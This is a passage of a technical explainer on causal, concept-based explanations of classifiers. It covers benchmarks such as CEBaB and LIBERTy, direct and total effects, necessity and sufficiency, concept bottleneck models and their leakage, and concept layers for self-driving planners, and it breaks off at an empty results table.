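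Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the classifier's internals, by removing the image regions that each method picked. With the image classifier ResNet50, removing OCCAM's concepts reduced confidence by an average of 47%, compared with 44% for CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each photo reduced it by 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of the photos, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

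A method can produce a bigger drop by removing more of the picture, so a bigger drop is not necessarily a more accurate estimate. For macaws, OCCAM found large effects for "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" but very small ones for "beak" and "eye". Russo and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies little on the shape of the beak. But the outline of "parrot" presumably covers the whole bird, so a large drop is expected when it is removed. In a volleyball photo, "youth" was a core concept for one model. Painting out the youth probably means painting out a player, so the result is little evidence about whether age matters.

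The edits may also leave traces that affect the classifier. The researchers compared the original and edited photos using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ overall. The distance was 0.76 (0 means no difference) on the photos used for the comparison with CE-FAM, and they concluded that the drops were genuine. But a small overall difference does not rule out a misleading smudge in a particular photo. OCCAM also only compares a concept's presence with its absence, so it can estimate the effect of a belly being in the picture but not of the belly being yellow instead of white.

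### Tests with reviews that people edited

To find out which estimates are right, researchers need cases where they know the effect. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise was different, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five other people checked each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the concept had the intended value. Running a model on the original and edited reviews gives a reference ICaCE to compare with each method's estimate.

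Researchers can also use the edited reviews to compare the model with people. Changing the food in a review from bad to good raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and those of a BERT language model by 1.90. Changing the service raised people's ratings by 0.98 and BERT's by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT's ratings therefore has to give service more weight than people do, even if readers find that less plausible.

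Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, against a simple baseline that picks a real review with the right predicted concepts. No method clearly beat the baseline, although two matched it on at least one measure. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline was given the change to estimate and TCAV was not, but the baseline was still more accurate than several more elaborate methods.

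A year later, Gat and colleagues found that altered texts did much better. Using five models, they measured each method's average error over 24 concept changes. When ChatGPT wrote the altered reviews after seeing three examples, the error was 0.30, compared with 0.58 for the simple baseline. Matching with an encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings had an error of 0.66, the same as picking a review at random. A small language model trained on pairs of original and human-edited reviews had the lowest error, 0.28, but few users will have such pairs.

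### Tests with known causes

Toker and colleagues argue that human edits only approximate the true counterfactual. For their benchmark, LIBERTy, they instead wrote a structural causal model for each dataset and had GPT-4o turn its values into text. In the first dataset, a model predicts from interviews with nurses whether they will experience violence at work. In the second, it predicts a disease from medical forum posts, and in the third, it rates job applicants as weak, qualified or outstanding based on their personal statements.

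In the nurse interviews, for instance, age influences the length of a nurse's career:

career = 0.8 × age + noise, rounded to 0, 1 or 2

Age is 0 for the youngest group and 2 for the oldest. A career of 0 means 4–9 years, and 2 means 20–25 years. For a nurse in the youngest group with noise of 0.1, the equation gives a career of 0.1, which rounds to 0. To create the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, set age to 2 and compute the career again. The result is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the older nurse also has a longer career. GPT-4o then writes the new interview with the same outline and personal details, with its random variation switched off. The reference ICaCE is the difference between the outputs of the model being explained for the two interviews.

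They score each method in two ways. The first, the *error distance*, treats the estimated and reference effects as lists of probability changes and averages three numbers: the straight-line distance between the lists, the difference in their overall size, and the difference in their direction (1 minus the cosine similarity). Suppose the reference effect of a change in a CV is to shift the probabilities of "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding" by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and a method estimates −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The three numbers are 0.14, 0.09 and 0.06, so the error distance is about 0.10.

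*Order-faithfulness* measures whether a method ranks effects correctly, regardless of their size. If more experience raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.2 and a better education raises it by 0.05, a method that scores them 8 and 3 has ranked them correctly. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that a method gets right, over all texts, classes and pairs of changes. It is 1 for perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing.

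The idea comes from Gat and colleagues, who proved that a method using only observed data cannot always rank effects correctly. A hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the data, so the method gives the same ranking in both situations and must be wrong in one. They also proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals preserve the order if the approximations give the right output on average. In *TimeSAE*, a method for explaining time-series models, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) proved a version that allows for errors, as long as they are small compared with the effects. For example, any errors below 0.2 leave effects of 0.5 and 0.1 in the right order, but for effects of 0.12 and 0.10 the errors have to be below 0.01.

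Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without extra training. The table lists their main results for local explanations next to the errors that Gat and colleagues found on CEBaB. The benchmarks use different models and texts, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
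|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Text altered by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease posts only) | not tested | 0.65 | 0.46 |

### Why the ranking reversed

On CEBaB, altered texts had a clear lead, and matching with a fine-tuned encoder did no better than chance. On LIBERTy, matching with a fine-tuned encoder came first, while altered texts ranked effects no better than chance.

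Toker and colleagues attribute this to how people and language models edit text. Both make the smallest change needed, so a language model scores well on CEBaB by imitating the human editors. In LIBERTy, changing one concept also changes the concepts it influences. A language model that makes a nurse 50 years old may leave her with a five-year career, while the reference text gives her a longer one. Matching has an advantage here because the real cases in the pool come from the same causal model, in which older nurses usually have longer careers.

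However, one of Toker and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation poorly. Using the job applications, they tried four sets of instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the language model that altered the texts. If the main problem were that changes fail to spread to other concepts, telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed should have made the results worse. Instead, that instruction did best, with an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58. Telling Gemini to let the affected concepts change gave 0.57 and 0.54. They nevertheless describe this second instruction as the best one and use it for their main results, which may make altered texts look slightly worse than they are.

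Another possible reason is that different models produced the original and altered texts. GPT-4o generated all the originals, including the pool for matching, while Gemini generated the altered versions. A model fine-tuned only on GPT-4o's prose might respond to Gemini's style as well as to the changed concept. Using GPT-4o to alter the texts would help separate the two explanations.

The benchmarks also suit different questions. CEBaB is the closer test of what happens if an applicant changes one line of a CV, because that question calls for a minimal edit, while LIBERTy is closer for how the model would have treated the applicant had her life gone differently.

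The winning method also benefited from its encoder, a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the models under test, one of which was itself a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For that model, the method's error was only 0.16 and its order-faithfulness was 0.88. For GPT-4o, they were 0.48 and 0.70, barely better than the 0.52 and 0.68 of a method that matches on predicted concepts. Results for other large commercial models will probably be closer to the GPT-4o figures.

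LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, which Toker and colleagues consider acceptable because the aim is to measure what influences the model, and invented causes can influence a model just as real ones can. This is a good reason to trust the reference effects, but a weaker reason to expect the same method to perform best on CVs that people wrote, especially as the ranking has already reversed once between benchmarks. Human checkers found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the generated texts overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. The explained models and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024 or earlier, so a current language model might write better altered texts.

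The benchmark can also be used to check global explanations, which rank concepts by their average influence. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, the three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder replaced race with age in the top three, and altered texts replaced race with socioeconomic status. An applicant who suspected racial discrimination would have found no sign of it in either method's top three.

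## Concepts that influence each other or act together

Listing one effect per concept means assuming that each concept changes on its own. For the hiring rule, the effects on the score would be 0.50 for long experience and 0.10 for a degree. Those numbers are right for someone who adds a line to an existing CV, but they may be badly wrong for someone deciding whether to go to university, because a degree can change the rest of the CV too.

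### Direct and total effects

Suppose a degree helps people get jobs that they stay in, and nothing else links degrees to long experience. Then getting a degree raises the chance of long experience from 30% to 80%, so the degree also causes the 0.25 gap in average scores that comes from experience. The degree adds another 0.10 directly, so its total effect is 0.35.

The 0.10 is the *direct effect*, the change in the output when one concept changes and the other listed concepts stay fixed. The 0.35 is the *total effect*, which also includes the change in the output that the concept causes by influencing the others. A degree has no direct effect on the chance of an invitation, but its total effect is 50 percentage points.

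If age explains the whole pattern instead, the total effect is only 0.10. The rule and the applicant data are the same in both cases, so we need the causal diagram to know which number is right. The total effect may also lie between the two. If a degree raises the chance of long experience by 20 percentage points among people of the same age, its total effect is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20.

A list of total effects can also mislead readers, who may add them up. The total effect of a degree is 0.35 and that of long experience is 0.50, but someone who gains both scores only 0.60 more. The sum, 0.85, counts twice the 0.25 that a degree adds through experience.

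Bjøru and colleagues point out another weakness of direct effects, which is that they depend on which concepts the explanation includes. If "young" is the only concept used to explain a model's prediction for a photo, its whole effect is direct. If the explanation also includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect of "young" is zero, because a photo shows age only through those signs. The total effect is the same in both cases, so Bjøru and colleagues consider it the more consistent measure, but it requires a correct causal diagram.

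### The world's causes and the model's causes

The arrow from "degree" to "long experience" represents a causal effect in the world, not a step in the hiring rule. The rule adds up the two concepts as they appear on the CV, and would do the same even if degrees shortened careers.

In a more complicated model, the two diagrams can contradict each other. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts heart attacks from smoking. The model could predict heart attacks well even though, in the world, smoking causes lung cancer. A faithful explanation of the model would have to show the arrow going from lung cancer to smoking.

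A flat list of reasons doesn't show how the concepts are causally related. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lung cancer diagnosis explained by "cough" and "smoker". A reader could wrongly conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer. Cough medicine might well lower the risk the model predicts, but it would not lower the patient's actual risk.

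### Necessary and sufficient causes

Rejected applicants can't tell from an average effect on a score whether a degree would have got them an invitation. For that they need the *probability of sufficiency*, which is how likely it is that a degree would have brought an invitation to an applicant who had neither. The *probability of necessity* applies to applicants who have a degree and were invited, and is how likely it is that they would not have been invited without the degree.

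With experience held fixed, a degree changes the score but never the decision, so both probabilities are 0 for a degree. Both are 1 for long experience.

If a degree leads to experience, the answer depends on something nobody can observe. Each applicant either has a degree or doesn't, so we never see the same person's career both ways. We can still sort 100 imaginary applicants by what would happen to them in each case:

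| Type of applicant | Long experience with a degree | Long experience without one | Number if a degree never reduces experience | Number at the other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always experienced | yes | yes | 30 | 10 |
| Helped by a degree | yes | no | 50 | 70 |
| Held back by a degree | no | yes | 0 | 20 |
| Never experienced | no | no | 20 | 0 |

The data fix only two sums. With degrees, 80 of the 100 would have long experience, so "always" and "helped" add up to 80. Without degrees, 30 would have it, so "always" and "held back" add up to 30. Call the number of "always" applicants *a*. Then

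helped = 80 − a

held back = 30 − a

never = 100 − a − (80 − a) − (30 − a) = a − 10

None of these can be negative, so *a* lies between 10 and 30. Without a degree, the rule rejects the "helped" and the "never" applicants, who always number 70. A degree would have been enough for the "helped" ones:

probability of sufficiency = (80 − a) ÷ 70

This probability is 50 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.71 when *a* is 30, and 70 ÷ 70 = 1 when *a* is 10. The lower value is exact if a degree never reduces anyone's experience. That assumption may not hold, because people who spend years studying start work later. The calculation also assumes that applicants with and without degrees have the same mix of types, which is what "nothing else links the two" means. By the same reasoning, the probability that a degree was necessary for a successful graduate is (80 − a) ÷ 80, which lies between 0.63 and 0.88.

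For Maria, who has a degree but not enough experience, the data can't show whether skipping university would have got her an invitation. She is one of the 20 in 100 applicants who would lack long experience if they had a degree, so she belongs to either the "held back" or the "never" group. If a degree never reduces experience, all 20 are "never" applicants, and skipping university would certainly not have got her an invitation. At the other extreme, all 20 are "held back", and it certainly would have. The rule, the data and the diagram are the same in both cases. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two complete causal models that both fit the data can produce opposite explanations and present each as certain. The danger is greatest for unusual cases, where people may most need an explanation.

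### Putting a causal model in front of a classifier

To calculate such probabilities for real classifiers, Bjøru and colleagues combine three parts. The first is a structural causal model of the concepts, which represents how they influence each other in the world. The second is a mapping that turns concept values, together with everything about the input that the concepts leave out, into an actual input such as a photo. The third is the classifier, which they treat as a black box. To explain why a classifier labelled someone "young", the procedure is:

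1. Read the concept values from the photo and keep the rest of its content, such as the background, fixed.
2. Set one concept to a new value, for example from young to old.
3. Use the causal model to work out how likely each combination of the affected concepts now is, given what the photo showed.
4. Generate a photo for each combination and run the classifier on it.
5. Add up the probabilities of the combinations for which the label changes.

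The sum is the probability of sufficiency for this photo. It can serve as *p* in the sentence "The label would have been 'old' with probability *p* had this person been old."

Bjøru and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photos with yes-or-no labels for features such as glasses and makeup. They explained two classifiers, one for age and one for attractiveness. In their diagram for the age classifier, being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely. They generated four older versions of one woman the classifier had labelled "young". The classifier labelled the version without grey hair or glasses "young" and the other three "old". Someone who changed only her age would see just the version without grey hair or glasses, and conclude that being old would have made no difference to the label.

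The table compares the results with and without the causal model. The range covers every set of equations that fits both the data and the diagram.

| Change | Probability with the causal model | Range | Probability if concepts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman labelled young becomes old | 0.121 | 0.121–0.138 | 0.000 |
| Young people labelled young become old | 0.972 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.966 |
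| Young women labelled not attractive put on makeup | 0.410 | 0.401–0.442 | 0.353 |

For makeup, the gap arises because the diagram allows makeup to change how the nose and eyebrows look. A pointier nose alone was enough to change the label for 35% of the young women labelled not attractive. For age, including the diagram changes the result a great deal for the one woman but hardly at all for the group.

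The woman's 0.121 depends on the celebrity photos in CelebA as well as on the classifier. Few people in CelebA have grey hair, so the causal model assumes that more than three quarters of people never go grey, and it gives this woman only about a 7% chance of grey hair in old age. A more realistic assumption would raise her 0.121 without any change to the classifier.

Changes to concepts that influence nothing else on the list are easier to interpret. Among people labelled young, adding grey hair had a 0.318 probability of being enough to change the label, compared with 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing makeup. The figure for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, a difference worth investigating when checking the classifier for bias. However, Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their generated photos with grey hair were lower in quality, which may have contributed.

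The CelebA example may violate most of the framework's assumptions. The list of concepts must include those that can change the classifier's label, and no omitted concept may be related to them, but the researchers used only some of CelebA's 40 attributes. The generator must change only the intended concepts, but theirs represents age only as young or old. It may therefore make a middle-aged person look younger while adding glasses, and the explanation would then attribute to the glasses an effect caused by removing wrinkles.

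The causal model must also have the right arrows and no hidden common causes. Bjøru and colleagues learned most of the arrows from the data and had a language model choose many of the directions. The resulting model includes an arrow from gender to smiling, which they defend as shorthand for social expectations. They left out any link between age and gender because they judged the correlation between the two in CelebA to be spurious. The ranges in the table are calculated on the assumption that the arrows are correct, so they don't account for errors in these choices. In the CV example, removing the arrow from "degree" to "long experience" would reduce a probability of sufficiency from between 0.71 and 1 to zero.

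### The smallest sets that fix or flip an output

Concepts can also act together inside a model, whether or not they influence each other in the world. For example, a second employer might invite anyone with a degree *or* long experience. An applicant with both would still be invited after losing either one. Changing one concept at a time therefore gives both an effect of zero for this applicant, even though the employer considers nothing else.

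Canizales and colleagues solve this problem by looking for sets of concepts. An *abductive explanation* is a set that keeps the output the same even if the model loses all the other concepts. A *contrastive explanation* is a set whose removal changes the output. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough. For the applicant with both qualifications, {degree} and {long experience} are two abductive explanations, and {degree, long experience} is the only contrastive one. If the employer required both qualifications, the abductive and contrastive explanations would be swapped. A set of four concepts can be minimal even if a different concept would have been enough alone, so a minimal explanation is not always the shortest one.

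Canizales and colleagues look for sets of concepts that determine an image classifier's output, and test them by erasing other concepts from the classifier's activations. To find a direction for each concept, they feed captions to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, and learn a translation between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. This requires no labelled pictures of the concepts. A list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to check, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the classifier away from its original label. Under that assumption, one run with all other concepts erased can confirm that a set determines the output.

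Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. Across eight groups of images, the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks. The lowest rate was for satellite photos of rivers that the classifier had mistaken for annual crops. The researchers regard the results as support "in a probabilistic sense", but this is too generous for the river photos. If the label stays the same only about half the time when other concepts are restored, the set doesn't determine the output. Contrastive explanations are better supported, because erasing exactly those concepts did change the label. The researchers also prove that the simpler check gives the right definition of a minimal set even when the assumption fails.

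In one search, researchers found an average of more than 10,000 minimal sets, or abductive explanations, per image for lakes that a classifier had labelled as pasture. To make this manageable, they counted how often each set occurred across images with the same label or the same mistake. In most groups, ten or fewer sets were enough to explain every image, and sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than larger ones.

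Some of the common sets are easy to understand. "Harbour" alone could keep the label "ship", and "forest" alone could keep "deer", which suggests that the classifiers use the background. Others are baffling, such as "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" for ships and "smoke, rat and duck" for lakes mistaken for forests. A non-expert has no way to tell whether the classifier relies on odd cues or the direction for "sausage" also captures something else.

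These sets describe how the model uses concepts, without relying on a causal diagram of the world. Erasing "degree" leaves "experience" unchanged, so the sets do not show what getting a degree would lead to for a school-leaver.

### Learning the diagram

An expert can draw a causal diagram, or a *causal discovery* algorithm can look for one in data. These algorithms check which concepts remain related after accounting for others, but they often cannot determine which way an arrow points. In the CV example, even a diagram in which experience leads people to take degrees would fit the 80% and 30% figures.

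De Felice and colleagues counted the mistakes in learned causal diagrams, using data simulated from published ones. They ran a discovery algorithm, then used a language model with access to documents to decide the arrows that the data could not determine. On a benchmark called Sachs, which has 17 true links, the algorithm alone made 17 mistakes and the language model reduced them to 7. The language model hardly helped on larger diagrams, where mistakes fell from 19 to 18 on one with 52 links and stayed at 22 on one with 66. Treating every concept as a separate, direct cause of the outcome was much worse, with 74 and 117 mistakes on those two diagrams. Learned diagrams can still contain a third as many mistakes as there are true links. Results on a new problem may be worse, because the language model's training data could have included these well-known diagrams.

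*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to imitate the one being explained, using a diagram of how the concepts influence each other. The diagram is an input and can come from experts or causal discovery. The second model predicts each concept from the concepts that point to it in the diagram and a term specific to the case, then predicts the original model's score. The method doesn't change the original model, so that model loses no accuracy.

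On a task of recognising warblers in bird photos, the most accurate version came within 1.2 percentage points of the original score on average. Moreira and colleagues attribute its advantage to having the original score as one of its inputs. Without that input, the average error was about 6 points, similar to that of an imitator that used concepts without a causal diagram.

DiConStruct assumes that the listed concepts contain everything the original model needs, and that no hidden factor influences several concepts at once. Moreira and colleagues concede that the first assumption is strong. The test compares only the method's scores with the original model's, so a close match does not prove that the arrows between concepts are right. De Felice and colleagues object that DiConStruct learns its diagrams from observed data alone, which leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined. This is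 true of the experiments, but the method could also use a diagram drawn by an expert.

Another problem with DiConStruct is that its "total concept effects" are direct effects by the definitions used here, because Moreira and colleagues describe calculating them with all the other concepts held fixed. For the hiring rule, the method would draw an arrow from "degree" to "long experience" but report an effect of 0.10 for the degree, when the total effect under that same diagram is 0.35.

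*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) involves people at an earlier stage. They describe what an image model may be attending to, a discovery algorithm produces a diagram linking the resulting concepts to each other and to the output, and the method estimates effects from that diagram. People may notice a cue that nobody had listed, but the method assumes that they have noticed every important one. If they miss a background that is correlated with both a concept and the output, the algorithm may attribute the background's effect to the concept.

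Dominici and colleagues build the diagram into the model itself, which removes the need for an imitator. Their causal concept graph model learns to predict each concept, and the final label, from the other concepts. Training removes weak links and penalises loops, leaving a diagram that the model follows when it makes a prediction. Users can set a concept and watch the change spread along the arrows. They can also block a path. If "degree" affects the output only through "long experience", holding "long experience" constant removes the degree's influence.

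This approach requires examples labelled with every concept. It assumes that a sparse diagram without loops is adequate for the task, but not that the arrows match causal relations in the world. Before training, the link between two concepts is stronger in one direction only because one concept splits the examples more evenly than the other, so the difference is not evidence of what causes what. De Felice and colleagues criticise concept graph models for capturing associations rather than causes. This is a serious objection if a patient or an applicant uses the diagram to decide what to do, but not if the diagram is used only to describe the model, since a model may well rely on associations.

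*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that malicious actors might also use a wrong diagram deliberately, to hide a model's bias. Suppose a hiring model marks applicants down for career breaks, which women take more often because they do more of the childcare. If the employer's diagram has no arrow from sex to career breaks, the calculated effect of sex is zero. A rejected woman who sees only this result cannot tell that it came from a missing arrow.

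## Models built to decide through named concepts

Most of the methods so far take a finished model and test whether it uses a concept at all. Developers can avoid this step by building a model that computes every output only from scores for a list of named concepts. An explanation based on those scores can still be wrong, because a score can contain more information than its name suggests, and the concepts shown to a reader may not be the ones that changed the output.

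### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, g, turns an input x into a score for each named concept. The other, f, computes the output from those scores alone:

output = f(g(x))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though earlier systems had used the idea. One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays. It scores ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then computes the grade from those scores alone. To build it, they resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and penalised the network for wrong concept scores. This requires training examples labelled for every concept.

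Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values, separately.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces, mistakes included.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising (error in the output) + λ × (error in the concepts).

The number λ sets how much the concept labels influence training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing in training makes its neurons match the concepts they are named after.

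With joint training, the bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On X-rays graded from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error was 0.42, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. A second task was to tell 200 species of bird apart using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the photos and the ordinary network 17.5%, while independent and sequential training gave error rates of about 24%. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes trained to predict the same attributes from the ordinary network.

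### Correcting a wrong concept

Because f uses only the concept scores, a user can correct a wrong score and get a new output. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set the "bone spur" score to zero, and the model recalculates the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in their data. Correcting two of the ten X-ray findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the lowest error once all ten findings were correct, which makes sense because its f was trained on correct values. Real users would probably gain less from making corrections, since no radiologist took part and the simulated bird experts never made a mistake.

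When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The final step had learned to use scores that didn't match their names well, and the true values differed from those scores.

These corrections act on the causes of the model's prediction, not the causes of the real-world outcome. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting "swelling" could improve the predicted grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

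### When a score contains more than its name

Suppose an employer trains a joint bottleneck model on past hiring decisions that favoured applicants from one postcode. The only concepts are "degree" and "long experience". The model could learn to score "degree" at 0.9 for graduates from the favoured postcode and 0.8 for other graduates. Both scores mean "has a degree", so concept accuracy is perfect, but f can learn to treat scores above 0.85 differently. A rejected graduate who compares her explanation with a successful applicant's would find "has a degree" in both and no mention of the postcode.

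Researchers call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it is easy to miss because it doesn't hurt a model's performance. Leakage also explains how correcting a model's scores can make it less accurate. If someone sets both graduates' scores to exactly 1, the model loses the hidden information and any accuracy it provided. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns of this effect.

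The risk depends on the training method. Independent training uses only the true concept values to train f, so f can't learn to treat a score of 0.9 differently from 0.8. Sequential training uses g's scores instead, so f can learn to use any extra information they contain. Joint training can also lead g to add information to its scores that helps f predict.

One way to detect leakage is to look for accuracy that the concepts can't account for. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines it as

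leakage = (model's accuracy) − (best possible accuracy from the true concepts), or 0 if this is negative

If degree and experience allow at most 80% correct predictions and the model reaches 88%, the other 8 points came from other information. The best possible accuracy is rarely known, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* trains two simple classifiers instead, one on the true concept values and one on the predicted scores, and compares how well they do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) swaps the correct concept values into a trained model and checks whether its accuracy falls. It also retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the examples, so that the labels carry no information about the input or the output. A model that stays accurate after this shuffling is getting its information from outside the labels. By these tests, a "label-free" bottleneck,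 which doesn't need hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly.

Other measures count information directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals than its true value does, both about the output and about the other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs. On the output measure, where 0 means no leakage, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a variant called ProbCBM scored 0.108. ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, but it predicts the output from the image and not from its concepts. Nothing leaks through concepts that the model doesn't use, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

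Some leakage may be worth having because, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes, restricting the final step to the concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy in some designs. When the list of concepts is incomplete, Koh and colleagues suggest openly adding a side channel that carries information straight from the input to the output. But the side channel may also carry a listed concept, so nobody can cleanly change that concept. A developer who cares most about accuracy may accept leakage or a side channel, although both hide the postcode's influence from the rejected graduate.

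A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels may encourage this, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise a species by its head and predict "yellow belly" without using the belly. Koh and colleagues also trained models on images with each species pasted onto its own kind of scenery, then changed the scenery for the test. The joint bottleneck model got the species wrong 48% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Its concept error rate was about 7%, up from 3% on the original photos, which suggests that the scenery also affected some of the attribute scores.

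### A concept layer for a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) adapted the bottleneck to a planner, the network that decides how a car should move, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, keeps the trained planner frozen and adds a layer that scores named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and a final step that computes the driving decision from those scores. Training penalises the added parts for departing from the original planner's decisions and for getting the concepts wrong.

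The study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. In the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Zewe (2026) describes the concepts as a faithful account of the car's decisions. Tomov (2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Motional and one of CW-Net's developers, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the system's driving ability differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%. Tomov explains that the team calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the system acts only on the concepts. If the car brakes, a concept made it brake, and the car can display which one.

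The argument is right that every decision passes through the concepts. It doesn't follow that the concept on the display is the one that mattered. Take a made-up planner with the rule

braking = 0.1 × (close to cyclist) + 5 × (approaching stopped vehicle)

and a display that shows every concept with a score above 0.5. At one moment, "close to cyclist" scores 0.9 and "approaching stopped vehicle" 0.02, so the braking is 0.19. A second later, the vehicle score has crept up to 0.12 and the braking jumps to 0.69. The display has shown "close to cyclist" the whole time. The decision comes entirely from the concepts, but the driver will blame the cyclist for braking that came from a concept the display treats as absent.

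Kenny and colleagues also report weak concept accuracy, so the concept named on the display may not match what is on the road. One of their road tests used a variant that computed the concepts in parallel with the decision instead of basing the decision on them, so the argument for faithfulness doesn't apply to that test.

### Swapping concepts between similar cases

Two years after the first version of the CW-Net study, its co-author Julie Shah of MIT helped test the argument. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure which concepts affect the output and a new model, CCW-Net, trained to do well in this respect.

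Their method comes from mediation analysis, which researchers in medicine and economics use to find out how much of an effect passes through each of several mediators. Here, the mediators are the model's own concept representations:

total effect = direct effect + (effect through each concept, added up) + interactions

The direct effect is zero because the model predicts only from its concepts. The effect through each concept still has to be measured.

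One of the tests is a flight simulator in which an aircraft chases another. The model has four concepts. In "lead pursuit" the chasing aircraft's nose points ahead of its target and in "lag pursuit" behind it, and the other two concepts are "climb" and "dive". Exactly one of each pair is present at any time. The measurement works like this:

1. Choose two sets of test cases that differ in one respect, such as climbing aircraft in lead pursuit and climbing aircraft in lag pursuit.
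2. For a given case, draw a similar case from each set, favouring the closest matches.
3. Build a hybrid that takes some concept representations from one match and some from the other, and compute the controls from it.
4. Switch one concept from the first match to the second and record how far the controls move. "Lead" and "lag" switch together, so that every hybrid has a combination that occurs in real cases.
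5. Average the result over many cases and matches, and over every order in which the concepts can be switched.

In this comparison, "climb" is present in both matches and "dive" is absent from both. Switching "climb" may reasonably move the controls a little, because one aircraft may be climbing more steeply, but switching "dive" shouldn't move them at all. If it does, the model is using information in the "dive" number that has nothing to do with whether the aircraft is diving.

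Rountree and colleagues rate each concept by its effect in comparisons that leave its label unchanged, then calculate the share of the total that comes from concepts labelled present. In a racing game where only one concept is present at a time, that concept changes in every comparison, so they use the effect of the switched pair instead. A share of 94.5% therefore means that concepts labelled present account for 94.5% of the total measured effect, not that they explain 94.5% of the decisions.

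### Necessity, sufficiency and independence

CCW-Net also wraps a frozen model in a concept layer, but it can represent each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of the single score CW-Net uses. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe details such as how steep a climb is. The final step takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to it.

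Rountree and colleagues then add three criteria to the training, each of which penalises the model when it fails:

- *Sufficiency*: start with every concept at zero, measure what each present concept contributes alone, and add up the contributions. The result should be the correct output.
- *Independence*: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the whole change in output, with nothing left over for combinations.
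- *Necessity*: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that represents its presence should leave the output unchanged. A separate generative model supplies the replacement.

The hiring rule from the introduction meets the criteria of sufficiency and independence. With both concepts at zero, the score is 0.2. Maria's degree adds 0.1 and her missing experience adds nothing, which gives her actual score of 0.3. An optional fourth penalty applies when several concepts are present but only one contributes much to the score.

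### How much the present concepts contribute

The table shows the share of the effect that came from concepts labelled present. The last column gives the share we would expect if every concept had the same effect, whether present or not.

| Test | Model | Share from present concepts | Share if all had equal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
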